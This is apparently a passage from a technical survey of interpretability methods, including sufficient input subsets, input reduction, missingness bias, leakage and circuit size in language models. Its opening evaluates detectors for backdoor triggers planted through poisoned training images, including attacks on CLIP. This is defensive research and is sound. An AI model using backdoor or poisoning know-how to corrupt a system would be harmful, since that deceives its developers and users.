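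AUROC hides this problem because, unlike average precision, it doesn't depend on how common the bad cases are. Average precision is based on the share of flags that are correct at different thresholds. In the original tests of Cognitive Distillation, where 5% of images had triggers, average precision was 76.78% on training images and 71.69% on test images, far below the AUROCs of around 95%. For one attack on ResNet-18, the AUROC was 95.71% and the average precision was 37.00%. The gap would usually be wider if the trigger rate were 0.01%, which can be enough to attack CLIP.

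The threshold is also hard to choose. Huang and colleagues also tried flagging every test image whose mask was more than one standard deviation smaller than the average. For the small square on ResNet-18, this caught every image with the trigger but also flagged 14.54% of the clean images. At those rates, in a set of 10,000 images of which 500 had the trigger, only 27% of the flagged images would have it. The method separated the two groups almost perfectly, so a lower threshold would have avoided most of the false alarms. But a defender who has only clean images doesn't know how small the masks of triggered images are, and so can't tell how far to lower the threshold. If mask sizes follow a bell curve, a threshold one standard deviation below the mean will flag about 16% of clean images, however well the method separates the two groups.

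The VeriX+ results need a similar correction, because half the decisions in that test were wrong, but the fully connected digit network is wrong only about 6% of the time. If the detector classified 82% of both right and wrong decisions correctly, about 23% of the decisions it flagged in normal use would be wrong.

The importance of false alarms depends on what happens to the flagged items. In the CLIP study, Huang and colleagues discarded the 10% of training images that a distance-based detector scored highest, then retrained the model. Most of the attacks then worked less than 1% of the time, and the model's accuracy hardly changed, even though nearly all the discarded images were free of triggers. A developer with millions of images can do without some good ones, but a bank that treated one in twenty sound loan decisions as suspect would need people to review all those decisions.

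## Classifiers that decide from fragments of the input

Small sufficient sets also exist in networks that nobody has tampered with. Researchers have cut photographs down to a few dozen pixels, and questions down to a single word, without changing the network's answer. They disagree about whether a network that can answer from such a fragment also relies on that fragment when it is given the whole input.

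### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, proposed a search that works on any model and needs no verifier. It uses a score $f(x)$, such as the probability the model gives to its chosen class, and a threshold $\tau$. A set $S$ is sufficient if

$$f(x_S) \ge \tau .$$

To get $x_S$, the analyst keeps the features in $S$ and masks the others, usually by giving them their average value over the dataset. The search has four steps:

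1. Try masking each remaining feature, and permanently mask the one whose loss lowers the score least.
2. Repeat until no features remain, and record the order.
3. Restore the features in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the score reaches $\tau$. The restored features are the sufficient set.
4. Mask that set in the original input and search the remaining features for another one. Stop when they can't reach $\tau$ by themselves.

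The search continues to the empty input because the score can fall below the threshold and then rise again as more features go.

"Sufficient" means much less here than in the verified searches, because each set has passed a test against only one replacement for the missing features. But the fourth step can find grounds that a single set would leave out. In the postcode example, with 0 as the mask, the search returns both $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$, in either order. It would miss a second ground that shares a feature with the first. For example, the bank might refuse people who have a listed postcode and either a low income or large debts. If the search found postcode and income first, masking those two would end it before it reached the debts.

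### Photographs with 95% of the pixels masked

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied this search to three networks trained on CIFAR-10. At a threshold of 99% confidence, the average set had between 22 and 26 of an image's 1,024 pixels. These pixels looked like scattered dots. The researchers call it overinterpretation when a network treats parts of an image that mean nothing to a person as strong evidence for a class.

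They also studied ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The original search would take about four billion runs of the network per photograph, so they used a faster version that removes 100 pixels at a time. The network Inception v3 needed 9% of a photograph's pixels, on average, to be 90% confident. In a photograph of a pizza, those pixels mostly showed the rim of the plate and the table, and in one of a traffic light, they showed sky.

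The researchers then kept only the highest-ranked pixels in every image (5% for CIFAR-10 and 10% for ImageNet) and set the rest to zero. They tested the original networks on these fragments and also trained new networks on them.

| Trained on | Tested on | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | ImageNet, Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | Full images | 95.2% | 77.2% |
| Full images | Selected pixels | 94.8% | 73.9% |
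| Full images | Random pixels | 10.1% | 0.8% |
| Selected pixels | Selected pixels | 95.0% | 71.4% |
| Random pixels | Random pixels | 51.3% | 64.5% |

People did far worse than the networks. Four participants classified fragments of 100 CIFAR-10 images that the networks had got right with at least 99% confidence. The participants were right 19.2% of the time when they saw 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with half. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, and people get about 94% of the full images right.

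On ImageNet, the sufficient sets clustered along the borders of the photographs, although the object is usually near the centre. Carter and colleagues conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. But the location of the pixels depends partly on the search method. On CIFAR-10, the faster search also favoured the edges, while the original search mostly didn't. The original search favoured an edge for only one network, ResNet20. This was due to how the search broke ties, and breaking them randomly moved the pixels towards the centre. The border pixels are enough for the network's answer, but other pixels may be enough too.

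Images that the CIFAR-10 networks got wrong had smaller sets, on average, than images they got right, at every confidence threshold. This matches the small masks of backdoored images and is the opposite of the VeriX+ result, where wrong decisions had larger sets. The networks were less confident about the images they got wrong, which would normally make the sets larger, so confidence doesn't explain the difference. These averages don't show how many individual errors a size threshold would catch.

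Two changes made the sets larger. The first was ensembling, which averages the outputs of several separately trained networks. Five ResNet18 networks together reached 96.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.2% for one. Some of the increase in set size follows from the method itself, because a fragment has to work on several networks at once. The second was input dropout, which sets a random fifth of the pixels to zero in both training and testing. ResNet18's accuracy fell to 94.2% on normal images but rose from 75.1% to 80.4% on images with added noise, blur and other damage. The network became more robust, but this doesn't prove that it had been relying on the small sets before.

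### Questions cut down to one word

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) applies a similar method, called input reduction, to text. The method repeatedly deletes the word that matters least to the model's confidence, and stops when any further deletion would change the answer.

One example comes from SQuAD, a dataset in which a model reads a paragraph and picks out the phrase that answers a question. In this paragraph, John Jacob Astor gave Nikola Tesla money for a new lighting system, but Tesla spent it on his Colorado Springs experiments. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model picks the right phrase with 78% confidence. When the question is cut to the single word "did", the model picks the same phrase with 91% confidence.

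The researchers also tested questions about pictures (the VQA dataset) and pairs of sentences where the model must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI). They shortened only the question or the second sentence, so the one-word count for the Tesla question does not include the paragraph. The model still had the full paragraph, which contains only a few plausible answers.

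| Dataset | Average words left | Human score, original | Human score, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 80.6% | 31.7% |
| VQA | 2.30 | 76.1% | 40.6% |
| SNLI, second sentence follows | 1.50 (all pairs) | 76.4% | 27.7% |

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Training rewards a model for being sure of the right answer to a proper question, but never teaches it to be unsure about gibberish. Their remedy is to train the model further, on both the original examples $x$ and the reduced ones $\tilde{x}$, to maximise

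$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big).$$

The first term rewards correct answers, and the second rewards entropy, $H$, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. After this training, accuracy on normal examples hardly changed, but reduced questions grew to an average of 4.97 words on SQuAD and 2.87 on VQA. The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?". People scored 51.6% on the new reduced SQuAD questions, up from 31.7% on the earlier ones.

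Another of their examples is more worrying than "did". A paragraph says where two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised before the Super Bowl. The question asks about the Broncos, and the method deletes "Broncos" first. No reader could then tell which team the question means, but the model's answer and confidence stay almost the same. The question is still close to normal English after one deletion, so the result is hard to blame on a bizarre input. The obvious next test would be to ask about the Panthers and see whether the answer changes.

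### Whether the model relies on the fragment

Carter and colleagues interpret the image fragments as shortcuts that actually predict the class in these datasets. Alternatively, a heavily masked image may be so unlike anything in training that the network's prediction for it reveals little about how the network handles the full image.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) showed that masks can be badly misleading. When the researchers blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs, the network ResNet-50 began to label them as mazes, cartons and crossword puzzles, apparently because it was classifying the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of the image was black, its new answers were mostly unrelated to the original picture. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of separate patches, did much better when the researchers left patches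 out instead of blacking them out. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half the patches missing also made its answers much more stable.

This bias can make a count too high or too low, depending on the class. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a network that finds brain tumours in scans. Masking irrelevant parts of a scan with black squares can change the network's answer from "tumour" to "healthy" while the tumour is still visible. A search for the smallest set of pixels behind a "tumour" answer would therefore have to keep irrelevant pixels just to counteract the mask. A "healthy" answer might need no pixels at all, so a comparison of the two counts would mostly measure the effect of the masking.

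Sridhar and colleagues found a correction that takes little compute. It applies a linear adjustment to the network's output scores and leaves the network unchanged. It reduced the bias for medical images, for text with Llama 3.1 8B, and for tables of patient data. They conclude that the bias is often superficial. But as with any substitute model, a count for the corrected model may not apply to the original.

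Masking alone can't explain the CIFAR-10 result, because the same network did no better than guessing on random 5% fragments, so the fragments found by the search are rare exceptions. There are more than $10^{86}$ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, and a search over that many options may find a set that happens to push the network towards the right class, even if the network would never use that set on a full image.

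#### Training on the fragments alone

Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the fragments to test whether the fragments worked only because of a quirk in the original network. If so, a new network should have learned little from them, but it reached 95.0% accuracy. The researchers conclude that the fragments contain real patterns that carry over from the training images to the test images.

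Later work on leakage makes this result much less convincing. Suppose a clerk who knows the bank's decision on each loan form covers all but one field, leaving the postcode visible on refused forms and the phone number visible on approved ones. A new colleague could soon get every decision right from which field is visible, without learning anything about postcodes. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) demonstrates the same problem with images, where a retrained classifier can infer the class from the location of the masked pixels alone. According to *Don't be fooled* (2023), features chosen with knowledge of the true label can even predict that label better than the full input does.

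Carter and colleagues guarded against this by choosing pixels that supported the original network's answer, not the true label. This keeps the true label out of the fragments, but the original network's answer can still leak into them, and the results suggest that it did.

| Network that chose the pixels | Its accuracy on full images | New network trained on the pixels | New network's accuracy on the pixels |
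|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | ResNet18 | 95.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | ResNet20 | 94.9% |
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | ResNet20 | 92.5% |
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | ResNet18 | 92.5% |

The new network's accuracy matches that of the network that chose the pixels. ResNet20 is more accurate on the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 chose than on full images, and ResNet18 is less accurate than usual on the 5% that ResNet20 chose. The simplest explanation is that the new network learns to infer the old network's prediction from the fragment. If so, the 95.0% accuracy does not measure how much the pixels themselves reveal about the object.

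The networks trained on random pixels avoid this problem, because a random choice of pixels can't reveal the class. Their accuracies of 51.3% on CIFAR-10 and 64.5% on ImageNet are well above chance, so sparse pixels carry a lot of information. Using that information isn't necessarily a shortcut, since ten percent of an ImageNet photograph, spread evenly, holds about as many pixels as a thumbnail 95 pixels wide, and a person can recognise most things in a thumbnail. A fairer test of the border pixels would keep the same strip in every photograph.

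Leakage can also make an explanation too short. *Hide&Seek* (2026) studies methods that train one network to select features and another to predict from them. Suppose a bank judges business loans by turnover and personal loans by salary. The selecting network can leave out the loan type, which determines which rule applies, because selecting turnover already reveals that the loan is for a business. The explanation then lists one feature, although the decision depends on two.

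#### Whether fragments work on other models

If a fragment contains a pattern that any network would learn from the data, other networks should also classify it correctly. But a second ResNet18, trained on the same images from a different random start, classified only 25.8% of the first network's image fragments correctly. Carter and colleagues infer that a network could learn many different patterns. The result is equally consistent with fragments that exploit quirks of the first network.

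Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, repeated the question-reduction experiment with BERT and XLNet, language models already trained on large amounts of text. Their reduced SQuAD questions were just as short, although these models should have estimated their uncertainty better, and 40% of the reduced questions had no words left. The words kept by models with different random starts overlapped by 57.1%, compared with 13.8% for words chosen at random.

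The reduced questions also worked on models trained on other datasets. On average, they closed 46.6% of the gap between those models' scores on random questions of the same length and their scores on full questions. Longpre and colleagues doubt both explanations, because a quirk of one dataset shouldn't work elsewhere and better-calibrated models didn't need more words. They suggest that the fragments contain useful signals that people can't interpret. Alternatively, the datasets may share a bias. All of them ask for a phrase from a passage, and a model that has learned which phrases people tend to ask about could often answer without seeing the question.

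They also trained a model to be unsure about the fragments, which should improve its scores on new datasets if the fragments were harmful shortcuts. The model's reduced questions became longer and easier for people to answer, but its score on other datasets fell by 2.7 points on average. The change varied a lot between datasets, so the safest conclusion is that the training didn't help. *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reports the same for models trained to be unsure when words or sentences are missing or shuffled. So a tiny sufficient set is not a reliable sign that a model will fail on new data, and making the set larger does not reliably improve the model's performance there.

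#### Simplifying the whole image

Another way to avoid masks is to simplify the image. In *When Less Is More*, Schirrmeister, Hooker and colleagues (2022) measured an image's complexity by the number of bits a separate image model needs to encode it. They trained a network to simplify the training images, while requiring that a classifier trained on the simplified versions still work on the originals. Without that requirement, they note, the network could turn every image of a class into the same picture, which would be an extreme form of leakage.

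The method can expose a real shortcut. When the researchers drew horizontal or vertical stripes over CIFAR-10 photographs and asked the classifier only for the stripes' direction, the simplifier removed almost everything except the tips of the vertical stripes. But on the normal CIFAR-10 task, accuracy fell as the images were simplified, and fell more than on simpler datasets. Measured this way, CIFAR-10 classifiers seem to need much more of the image than 51 pixels.

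### How many features ordinary predictions need

Khadka, Shree and colleagues (2024) tested whether predictions usually depend on interactions between only a few features. They borrowed the idea from a software testing method that tries every combination of a few inputs at a time. They used three tabular datasets, on incomes, mushrooms and breast cancer, and three standard models, none of them a neural network. For each prediction, they ranked the features by SHAP values, which divide a prediction into a contribution from each feature, then looked for the smallest group that determined the result. Most predictions needed only a subset of the features.

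This doesn't establish that the features interact. One of the models was logistic regression, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so a few large contributions can determine a prediction without any interaction. But if small groups of features are normal, a small count is no more a warning sign here than it was for the credit models that Sun and colleagues tested.

### A shortcut based on text length

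In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) found a likely one-cue shortcut without looking for a sufficient set. He trained a language model, XLM-RoBERTa, to detect fake news in Urdu. It correctly classified 92.9% of unseen articles from the same dataset. On a second dataset, it labelled 13,350 of 13,388 articles as fake, although almost exactly half were real.

To find the cause, Haroon compared the average length of real and fake articles. In the first dataset, fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35, because the real news was mostly short agency reports. In the second, both kinds averaged between 160 and 170 words, so a model that had learned "long means fake" would call nearly all of them fake. A model he trained on the second dataset, where length did not distinguish real from fake, was right about 77% of the time on the first.

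The diagnosis is plausible but not certain. When Haroon cut every article in the first dataset to at most 50 words and retrained the model, its accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points. Either the model could classify articles nearly as well from their content, or the remaining difference in length was enough. The datasets also differ in subject, with more politics in the first and more cricket and films in the second. A more direct test would shorten the articles in the second dataset to 35 words and check whether the original model starts classifying them as real.

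Counting the words a decision depends on would not have shown that this shortcut uses a single concept, length. Suppose a model calls every article of more than 75 words fake. If an analyst deletes words from a 165-word article, the answer stays "fake" until 75 are left, so the count is 76, and any 76 of the words would give the same answer. If she replaces each word with a placeholder, the length never changes and the count is zero. She would get a count of one only if she already suspected length and listed it as a feature. Testing the model on a second dataset would have alerted her to a problem even if she had never thought of length.

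## Circuit size in language models and the choice of unit

Counting words could not expose the fake-news model's likely shortcut, which is length rather than any particular word. But a single neuron might encode length, and an analyst who counted neurons could find it. She would first have to decide what to count as one part of the network, and that choice can change the count a hundredfold for the same model and behaviour.

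### Transformers trained with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) make the best case for small circuits. They trained small transformers on Python code while holding nearly all the weights (the strengths of the connections) at zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't spread a concept across hundreds of others, so training pushes the model to represent each concept in a few places.

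The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, it has to close a string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it. A node in these circuits is a single neuron or a channel through which a layer reads or writes. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

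The search gives every node a switch, and a node that is off keeps its average value over the training text. The search adjusts the switches to reduce both the task error and the number of nodes left on. The researchers compared circuits at a fixed loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

Circuits in the sparse models had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models (ordinary ones, with no limit on their weights) that predicted code equally well. When the researchers removed only the circuit and left everything else, the model did far worse on the task. This check matters because a small circuit could otherwise be one of several that can each do the task, just as the postcode hid a second ground for refusal.

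The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Early in the network, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where the model predicts the closing mark. The circuit's four main parts have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this task uses 9 of them.

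### A bracket rule that fails on long lists

The circuit for closing a list is even smaller, with 7 nodes and 4 edges. The model has to write one closing bracket at the end of a flat list and two at the end of a nested one. A programmer would count the brackets that are still open, but the model uses a cruder rule:

1. A channel marks every opening bracket.
2. An attention head averages the marks over all the text so far and treats the result as the depth of nesting.
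3. A second attention head compares this average with a threshold. The model writes two brackets if the average is above the threshold and one if it is below.

The average falls as the text gets longer, even if the number of brackets stays the same. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A flat list with one opening bracket in ten tokens has an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two has an average of 0.2, so the model closes both correctly. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average drops to 0.05 and the model writes one closing bracket too few. A stray opening bracket in a comment causes the opposite error. It gives a flat list two opening brackets in 12 tokens, which raises the average to 0.17, so the model closes the list as if it were nested.

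Gao and colleagues tried both tricks on the complete model, and both worked. The long lists also caused errors in the pruned circuit and in dense models of similar ability, so the weakness is not specific to sparse training.

People who count concepts hope for results like this, because the circuit was small enough to read and reading it showed where the model would fail. But the circuit's size alone would not have revealed the problem, since the string circuit is nearly as small and its rule appears to be sound.

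The count of seven nodes also depends on manual simplification. A later layer repeated part of the averaging, so the researchers removed the copy and strengthened the original to compensate. The parts left out of the final circuit include 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. The researchers had good evidence that the copy was redundant, because replacing it with a simple multiple of the original raised the model's loss less than a fifth as much as deleting it did. The rule can be understood without the copy, but disabling only the original might leave the rule working through the copy.

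Gao and colleagues acknowledge that replacing the removed nodes' values with averages is a lenient test. In early experiments, preserving the behaviour was much harder when those nodes could take any value seen in training. Later work has questioned whether pruned circuits follow the same rules as the full model. The method is also limited by the computation it requires, since sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of the same ability.

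Even in sparse models, most weights have no simple description. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) deleted one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters. The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least three-quarters of the damage, and restoring it only where the rule didn't apply undid at most a quarter.

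On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model reliably had such a rule, compared with 9.6% in another sparse model, 1.5% in a dense model with the same design, and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. Sparse training clearly raises this share, but a circuit of nine edges may still contain edges that do other things on other text.

### Whole components or single neurons

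In an ordinary model, an analyst can count a few large parts or many small ones. The large parts, called components here, are attention heads and MLP blocks, the layers of neurons that alternate with attention. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared components with single neurons in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. Each model had 234 to 1,188 components and about 229,000 to 350,000 MLP neurons.

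The six tasks included addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 inputs per task, the researchers estimated how much each unit contributed to the answer and, in their main results, took the top 10% as the circuit. They therefore chose the circuit's size in advance, which was about 23 components in the smallest case, or at least 22,900 when the units were neurons. These sizes are not concept counts, because the researchers did not look for the smallest set of units. The experiment tests whether a circuit contains the same units from one input to the next, and whether those units are specific to the task.

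Let $C_i$ be the circuit for input $i$, and let the task circuit $S$ contain every unit that appears in at least half of the $C_i$. The first measure is reuse, the average share of an input's circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

The second is the specificity gap. The researchers delete a task's own circuit and measure the drop in accuracy on that task, then subtract the average drop on the same task when they delete each of the other five tasks' circuits. If the gap is zero for addition, deleting the "addition circuit" hurts addition no more than deleting another task's circuit does, on average. The third is the Jaccard overlap of two circuits $A$ and $B$, which is the number of units they share divided by the number in at least one of them, $|A \cap B| / |A \cup B|$.

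| Measure | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 | 29.4 |
| Overlap between two scoring methods on the same task | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The component circuits were consistent but not specific to any one task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. A short list of components can therefore be uninformative. If a bank prints all its refusal letters on one printer, removing the printer would stop the letters, but the printer doesn't explain why the bank refused anyone.

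The neuron circuits had the opposite problem. Deleting a task's own neurons did much more damage than deleting another task's, except on a task about identifying the right name in a sentence. But typically about 96% of the neurons in an input's circuit appeared in fewer than half of the circuits for the task's other inputs. An analyst who worked out how the model did one addition would therefore have to start almost from scratch on the next.

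The last row of the table is the most worrying for counting, because changing the scoring method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods both estimate a unit's contribution to the answer, yet their component circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, or about 37% of their members if the circuits are the same size. With one of the methods, the circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, or about 72% of their members under the same assumption.

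### Neurons or autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders should avoid some of these problems, because their features are meant to match concepts better than neurons do. Li and Subramani tested this on Gemma-2-2B and found that circuits of autoencoder features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

Autoencoders may not make circuits smaller either. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to subjects, as in "The parents are". They measured how strongly the model prefers the right verb form to the wrong one, then set everything outside a circuit to its average. If $m$ is the strength of the preference, the share that the circuit recovers is

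$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{everything averaged})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{everything averaged})}.$$

Researchers usually call this score "faithfulness", although it measures only how well the circuit matches the output.

About 200 neurons gave almost full recovery, and removing them almost eliminated the preference. Circuits of autoencoder features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because they measured the model's own circuits in MLP outputs rather than neuron activations. An MLP block computes one activation per neuron, then mixes all the activations into a shorter list of outputs. Each output contains a little of many neurons, so a circuit built from outputs needs many more units, about 100 times as many in these tests as one built from activations.

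The autoencoder circuits could also include the autoencoder's error, meaning everything it failed to reconstruct, as if it were an ordinary feature. Such a circuit could have a low count even though one of its units stands for something large and unexplained.

The count can vary widely within one experiment, even for a single question. Arora and colleagues studied how a model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. After excluding 12 neurons by hand, they found 257 that each contributed at least 0.5% of the total score of the model's top answers. They picked 23 with particularly clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or weakening a group changed the model's answer for five of the six. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group,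 the model named the capitals of other states.

The count for the answer "Austin" could be 257 neurons, 23 describable neurons or 6 concepts. Only the list of six concepts is short enough to read comfortably, and the researchers reached it by leaving out 234 neurons that also contributed. The steering tests show that most of the six concepts matter, but not that the six together are enough to produce the answer.

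Other recent circuits use transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but approximate what MLP blocks compute instead of reconstructing their activations. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) searched for the transcoder features behind a simple task, in which the model should complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They set limits of 50 to 800 features per prompt but focused on 200 or fewer, because they considered circuits of 400 or more hard for people to understand. In Llama-3.2-1B, the best circuits recovered 30% of the preference for the right name with 50 features and 43% with 200.

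Some features had little effect alone but a large one together, like low income and large debts in the postcode example. A search that ranks features one by one can miss such features. Chen and colleagues improved the search to take these pairs into account, and 50 features then matched the output about as well as 75 had before.

| Circuit | Unit | Size | Behaviour recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string, Gao and colleagues | Nodes in a sparse model | 12 | Nearly all |
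| Matching a verb, Arora and colleagues | Neurons | About 200 | Nearly all |
| Matching a verb, Arora and colleagues | Edges between neurons | About 100,000 | Over 80% |
| Choosing a name, Chen and colleagues | Transcoder features | 200 | 43% |

The sizes in this table couldn't be ranked even if the tasks and models were the same. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each position in the text, while Gao and colleagues count it once, so a neuron that matters at five positions would add five to the first count and one to the second. Chen and colleagues also measure recovery starting from an altered prompt instead of average activations.

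### When one concept becomes several features

Suppose a bank's network refuses a student because of her low income, and an analyst explains the refusal with features from a learned dictionary. The concept, low income, is the same in every row of this invented example, but the dictionary represents it differently in each.

| How the dictionary represents low income | Count for the student | Features for all low-income refusals |
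|---|---|---|
| One feature | 1 | 1 |
| Separate features for low wages and low self-employed income | 1 | 2 |
| Two overlapping features, both needed for a refusal | 2 | 2 |
| A "student" feature covers students, and a "low income" feature covers everyone else | 1 | 2 |

Feature splitting, in the second row, leaves the count for one decision unchanged but makes a circuit for the whole task look larger. In the third row, the count for the student doubles although the refusal still has only one reason. The last row shows feature absorption, in which another feature activates in place of a concept's own feature on some inputs. The count stays at one, but the analyst would report that the bank refused the applicant for being a student, which is a different and more troubling reason.

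The amount of training text can affect how a dictionary divides up concepts. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained several dictionaries of the same size, with the same settings, for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. They compared each with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. A dictionary trained on 5 million tokens rebuilt the activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features closely matched a feature in the reference. With 50 million tokens, the share was 29%. More data did not reliably reduce absorption.

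Retraining a dictionary from a different random start also changes many of its features, but earlier studies that Ghosh and colleagues summarise found that the features as a set still cover much the same space. Two surveyors might likewise agree on the outline of a field but divide it into different numbers of plots. If a model's features work like this, a dictionary can capture what the model represents without showing how many concepts there are.

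### Counting features in the last layer

Image classifiers can have very small counts if the analyst looks only at the last step. In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use the features that a network passes to its final layer, where each class's score is a weighted sum:

$$F_k(x) = b_k + \sum_j W_{kj}\, z_j(x).$$

Here $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$, and $W_{kj}$ is its weight for class $k$. The method sorts the features by their contribution to the class the model originally predicted, then adds them one at a time, keeping the rest at zero. The count is the number of features added when that class first has the highest score.

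The median count was 1 for ResNet-50, 3 for a vision transformer, 4 for ConvNeXt and 7 for Swin. At least half of ResNet-50's predictions therefore have a count of 1, which was also normal for the credit models.

The method is quick but doesn't always find the smallest set. Suppose one feature adds 10 points to "fox" and 12 to "wolf", and another adds 8 to "fox" and nothing to "wolf". The method picks the first feature, which leaves "wolf" ahead, so it also picks the second and counts two features, even though the second alone would have put "fox" ahead.

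The features don't correspond neatly to concepts either. Geng and colleagues blurred parts of an image until a feature switched off, to find out what it responded to. Two ResNet features responded to fox ears, and one of them also responded to the tops of churches, perhaps because both are triangular. One ConvNeXt feature regularly appeared in the explanations for 534 of the 1,000 classes. An overseer who learned that a prediction depended on one feature would still need to know which of the feature's meanings applied.

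The explanations did help people predict a classifier's answers in some cases. Participants studied examples from a classifier of huskies and wolves, then predicted its answers on new images. By the last session, those who had seen the VisionLogic explanations were right 91% of the time, compared with 70% for those who had seen none. The explanations made no difference for images of two fox species.

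### How much a list of concepts leaves out

A list of named concepts is more useful if the analyst knows how much of the model's performance it accounts for. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe a completeness score for this. The analyst measures how strongly each concept is present in the activations and discards everything else. She then trains a new network to rebuild the activations from those measurements and passes the result through the rest of the model. The score is

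$$\eta = \frac{\text{accuracy using only the concepts} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}{\text{accuracy of the full model} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}.$$

If the model is right 90% of the time, the concepts alone are right 80% of the time, and guessing is right 50% of the time, the score is $(80 - 50)/(90 - 50) = 0.75$. A concept count could be the smallest number of concepts that reaches a chosen score, such as 0.95. This count would describe the model's performance on a whole dataset, not on a single decision.

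Yeh and colleagues give an example in which the score changes abruptly. A model answers "yes" if an odd number of ten features are present, and each feature is present half the time. All ten together have a score of 1. Any nine of them predict the answer no better than guessing, so their score is 0, and an analyst who had found only those nine might conclude that she had found nothing.

The score can also be too high, because it measures whether the concepts contain enough information to get the right answer, even if the model doesn't use them. If a network sorts the stars and moons by position but also represents their shape, "shape" alone would score 1.

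### Comparing counts across models, layers and dictionaries

Two published counts may differ only because they come from different search methods. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) presents a method for vision transformers that found circuits about ten times sparser than the best earlier method did, at similar accuracy. If an analyst used the new method on one model and the old method on another, the first model could look ten times simpler even if the two were identical.

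Zhang (2026) found in *Sparse but Not Simpler* that pruning a vision transformer made its circuits smaller when counted in weights but slightly larger when counted in nodes. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the trained model's weights, retrained it to recover accuracy, and compared circuits for 100 classes of image. Each circuit had to preserve the model's own decision on whether an image belonged to the class. The pruned models' circuits contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the original's. But removing 70% or 90% of the weights at random would shrink any part of the network by about 3.3 or 10 times, so a fair comparison has to account for the pruning itself. The pruned models' circuits contained 15.6% to 15.9% of the network's nodes, compared with 15.0% for the original's.

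Gao and colleagues also measured their 16-fold difference in edges, so part of it may have the same cause. Unlike Zhang's models, however, theirs were sparse during training. Zhang suggests that a model can organise its computation around sparse connections while it is learning, whereas later pruning only removes weights from an existing computation.

Zhang's comparison would have come out differently with other reasonable choices. Networks of this kind repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard size. When the analyst removes nodes, the rescaling amplifies those that remain, so a few nodes can have a larger effect than they do in the full model. Without a limit on this amplification, the pruned models' circuits could look smaller than the original's. The order of the training images also affected the result. In a test on 20 classes, one pruned model's circuits were 1.46 percentage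 points larger than the original's when the search used shuffled images and 6.1 points larger with sorted ones.

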